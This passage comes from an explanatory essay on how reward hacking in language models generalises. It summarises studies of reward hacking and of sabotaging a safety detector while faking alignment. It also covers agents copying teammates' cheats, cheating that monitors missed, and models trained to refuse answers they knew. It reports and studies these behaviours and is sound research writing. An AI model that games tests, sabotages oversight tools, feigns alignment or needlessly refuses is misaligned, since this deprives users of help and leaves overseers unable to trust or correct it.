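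At the strictest setting, one grader accepted only answers to which it gave a probability above 0.98. It rejected "Rome", the correct answer for the capital of the Roman Republic, because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96. The 750 training questions included 17 about capitals of former states. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 of these correctly, and the grader rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, on questions that were not in the training set, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model still gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had been refusing to name.

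To check that those few verdicts were the cause, they took a strict grader's verdicts and changed only those few by hand. The middle column below gives a rough calculation of the reward for answering across the 17 questions, assuming the grader rejected the five wrong answers.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Average reward for answering | Known former-state capitals refused later |
|---|---|---|
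| 0 | 12/17 = 0.71 | 31% |
| 4 | 8/17 = 0.47 | 85% |
| 12 | 0 | 97% |

Saying "I don't know" scores 0.5, so once the grader rejects four of the correct answers, abstaining on the whole category scores slightly higher than answering. This may also explain why the trained models were more extreme than their graders. One grader rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The model trained with that grader refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. Because the grader accepted 54% of correct answers about present-day states, answering those questions still scored higher than abstaining.

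The older picture therefore explains the refusals quite well once we know that the model treats former states as a group. It gives no reason to expect that grouping, because nothing in the reward referred to former states. The grouping also lowered the model's reward, since Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state answers that its own grader would have accepted. When a grader wrongly accepted a single answer, the model memorised it for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions.

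For developers, a grader's overall accuracy therefore matters less than whether its errors are concentrated in one category. Ordinary monitoring would not reveal the problem, because models trained by these graders refused about as many known answers overall as models trained by an equally strict grader that rejected answers at random. Combining five graders by majority vote didn't help, because they rejected the same answers.

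Yue and Vance had more success with no outside grader. They rewarded the model for giving the answer that most of its own earlier attempts agreed on, and for abstaining when the attempts disagreed. This achieved nearly the same true reward as training with an answer key, although the models still refused to give about a tenth of the former-state capitals they knew. The method suits short factual questions, where several attempts can agree. It would be harder to apply to a long coding task, and it can't correct an error that the model makes consistently.

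### Misconduct that the reward never paid for

The clearest evidence against the older picture comes from a study that Anthropic published in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers told a pretrained model about ways to game its reward, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned. When researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study itself, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misconduct.

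Training rewarded passing tests and did not score any of these other behaviours. A cleaning robot that learns to tip out its dust has no comparable reason to start sabotaging other machines. Researchers call broad misconduct that follows from narrow training *emergent misalignment*.

Anthropic tested several remedies. Training on human feedback made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks. *Inoculation prompting*, which told the model during training that exploiting the reward was acceptable, worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but its other misconduct fell sharply. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating increased misconduct. The proposed explanation is that cheating teaches a model to be the kind of system that breaks rules if the cheating is forbidden, but not if it is permitted.

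In a Markov decision process, adding a sentence to the prompt should not change the best policy if it changes neither the rewards nor the effects of actions. But it can change what a language model learns, because a policy-gradient update makes the rewarded behaviour more likely given the preceding prompt. A model trained to cheat when told that cheating is allowed generalises differently from one trained to cheat when told it is forbidden, even if both receive the same rewards.

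Rogero notes that inoculation is poorly understood and has known gaps, and that Anthropic's researchers recommend it only as one layer of protection. Inoculation does not fix the grader, so the model still learns to exploit the reward.

In a more recent study, *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found much less spread. They first trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then rewarded it for breaking those rules, to see whether the trained character would persist.

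Character training mostly didn't hold where the reward opposed it. In one experiment, the reward favoured answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests, up from 8%, while the character-trained models did so for 60%. By 120 steps, the rates were about the same. In the other experiment, both kinds of model learned to cheat in coding environments, and the original model's rate on one test rose from 3% to 38%. Continuing to reward models for following the constitution in separate conversations did not reduce the cheating.

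This strongly supports the prediction that optimisation exploits gaps, even when earlier training has taught the model not to. The damage also stayed fairly narrow, as the older picture predicts. Severe emergent misalignment remained near zero after both kinds of training, and the original model still refused plainly worded harmful requests. On short text tasks unlike the coding environments, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original. But harmful actions became somewhat more common in a separate test of agents, so some effects spread beyond the rewarded tasks.

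The models' reasoning would also be hard to predict from the reward. In 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a home-made knife was only a small weapon, compared with 34% of the original model's harmful answers. The character-trained models had kept their rules but learned to find reasons not to apply them. A developer who reads the reasoning might therefore spot the problem during training. After the models were trained on coding, however, monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original model's on one of the two benchmarks.

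The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results diverge. Anthropic's model had hints about manipulating rewards before training, and Khursheed and colleagues used a single small model and deliberately artificial rewards. Together the studies show that cheating can spread to other misconduct but doesn't always, and the older picture doesn't predict when it will.

### Copying other agents

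Cheating can spread through agents seeing each other's work, as well as through training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and more than 20,000 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Cheating rose to 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

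An optimiser should respond to news that a cheat succeeded, so that last figure is not surprising. The results for rejected cheats are harder to explain, because in the older picture an agent that learns a trick earns nothing should be less likely to try it. Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, and most agents copied it even when the label said "rejected". When an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down, 34% still cheated. Language models learn from human text to continue in the style of what they have read, so they may treat an example as a suggestion whatever its label, although the experiments don't establish this.

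The habit also carried over to new tasks. On a new task with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who catches a cheat should therefore both reject it and remove it from the shared record.

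### The dispute over the older picture

The economist Daron Acemoglu still regards badly chosen measures as the main problem. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), he argues that the trouble with current models comes from developers training them relentlessly on imperfect measures, such as user approval, engagement and benchmark scores, rather than from the models being too advanced. He expects this training to lead to cheating, overconfidence and flattery, just as similar measures did harm on social media. He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to well-defined fields such as legal work.

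There is good evidence that making measures harder to game helps. Thaman reports that simple changes to the test environment reduced exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88%, without lowering success on the tasks. Confining a model to one field should also help by limiting how it can exploit a faulty reward, just as the cleaning robot's faulty dust reward did no damage if the robot couldn't open its own bag.

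Making a measure simpler is less promising. The Boat Race reward is very simple, yet an agent can earn it without making progress. Many cybersecurity tests are scored just as simply, by whether the agent finds a hidden piece of text called a flag. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 such tasks and found that 37.1% of the passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating, for example by searching the web for a published solution. Telling the models not to cheat, with explicit rules and consequences, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, even though what counted as a pass did not change. But four models cheated more under some of the stricter prompts.

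Acemoglu's argument goes beyond the older picture by making a claim about how training generalises. He suspects that each round of training on a narrow measure distorts the whole model, because developers adjust the same underlying network for every task. Anthropic's 2025 result is some evidence for this. Acemoglu's leading example, the attack on Hugging Face, also involves more than a bad measure. In its recorded reasoning, one agent accepted that the attack was out of scope but noted that its peers were doing it.

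Critics such as Turner, who denies that training installs the reward as a model's goal, think it is misleading to start from the behavior that would maximize the reward. Inoculation prompting is probably their best evidence, because models that learned to exploit the same kind of reward then behaved very differently in other settings. On this view, developers should consider the prompts, examples and earlier training that surround a reward as carefully as the reward itself. The AI Security Institute similarly emphasizes training techniques.

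The reward still strongly influences how a model behaves. Yue and Vance changed only twelve verdicts, keeping the prompts and the model the same, and with a more lenient grader this raised refusals from 5% to 90%. Khursheed and colleagues' models learned what the reward favoured despite extensive training in good character.

The practical disagreement is whether repairing the grader is enough. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with a faulty grader and with a repaired one, each with prompts that permit cheating and prompts that forbid it, and then measuring misconduct on tasks that neither grader scores. If misconduct disappears with the repaired grader under both kinds of prompt, Acemoglu's emphasis on measures is the better guide for developers. If the prompt still makes a large difference, developers will need to test what else models learn in training, even after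 fixing the reward.
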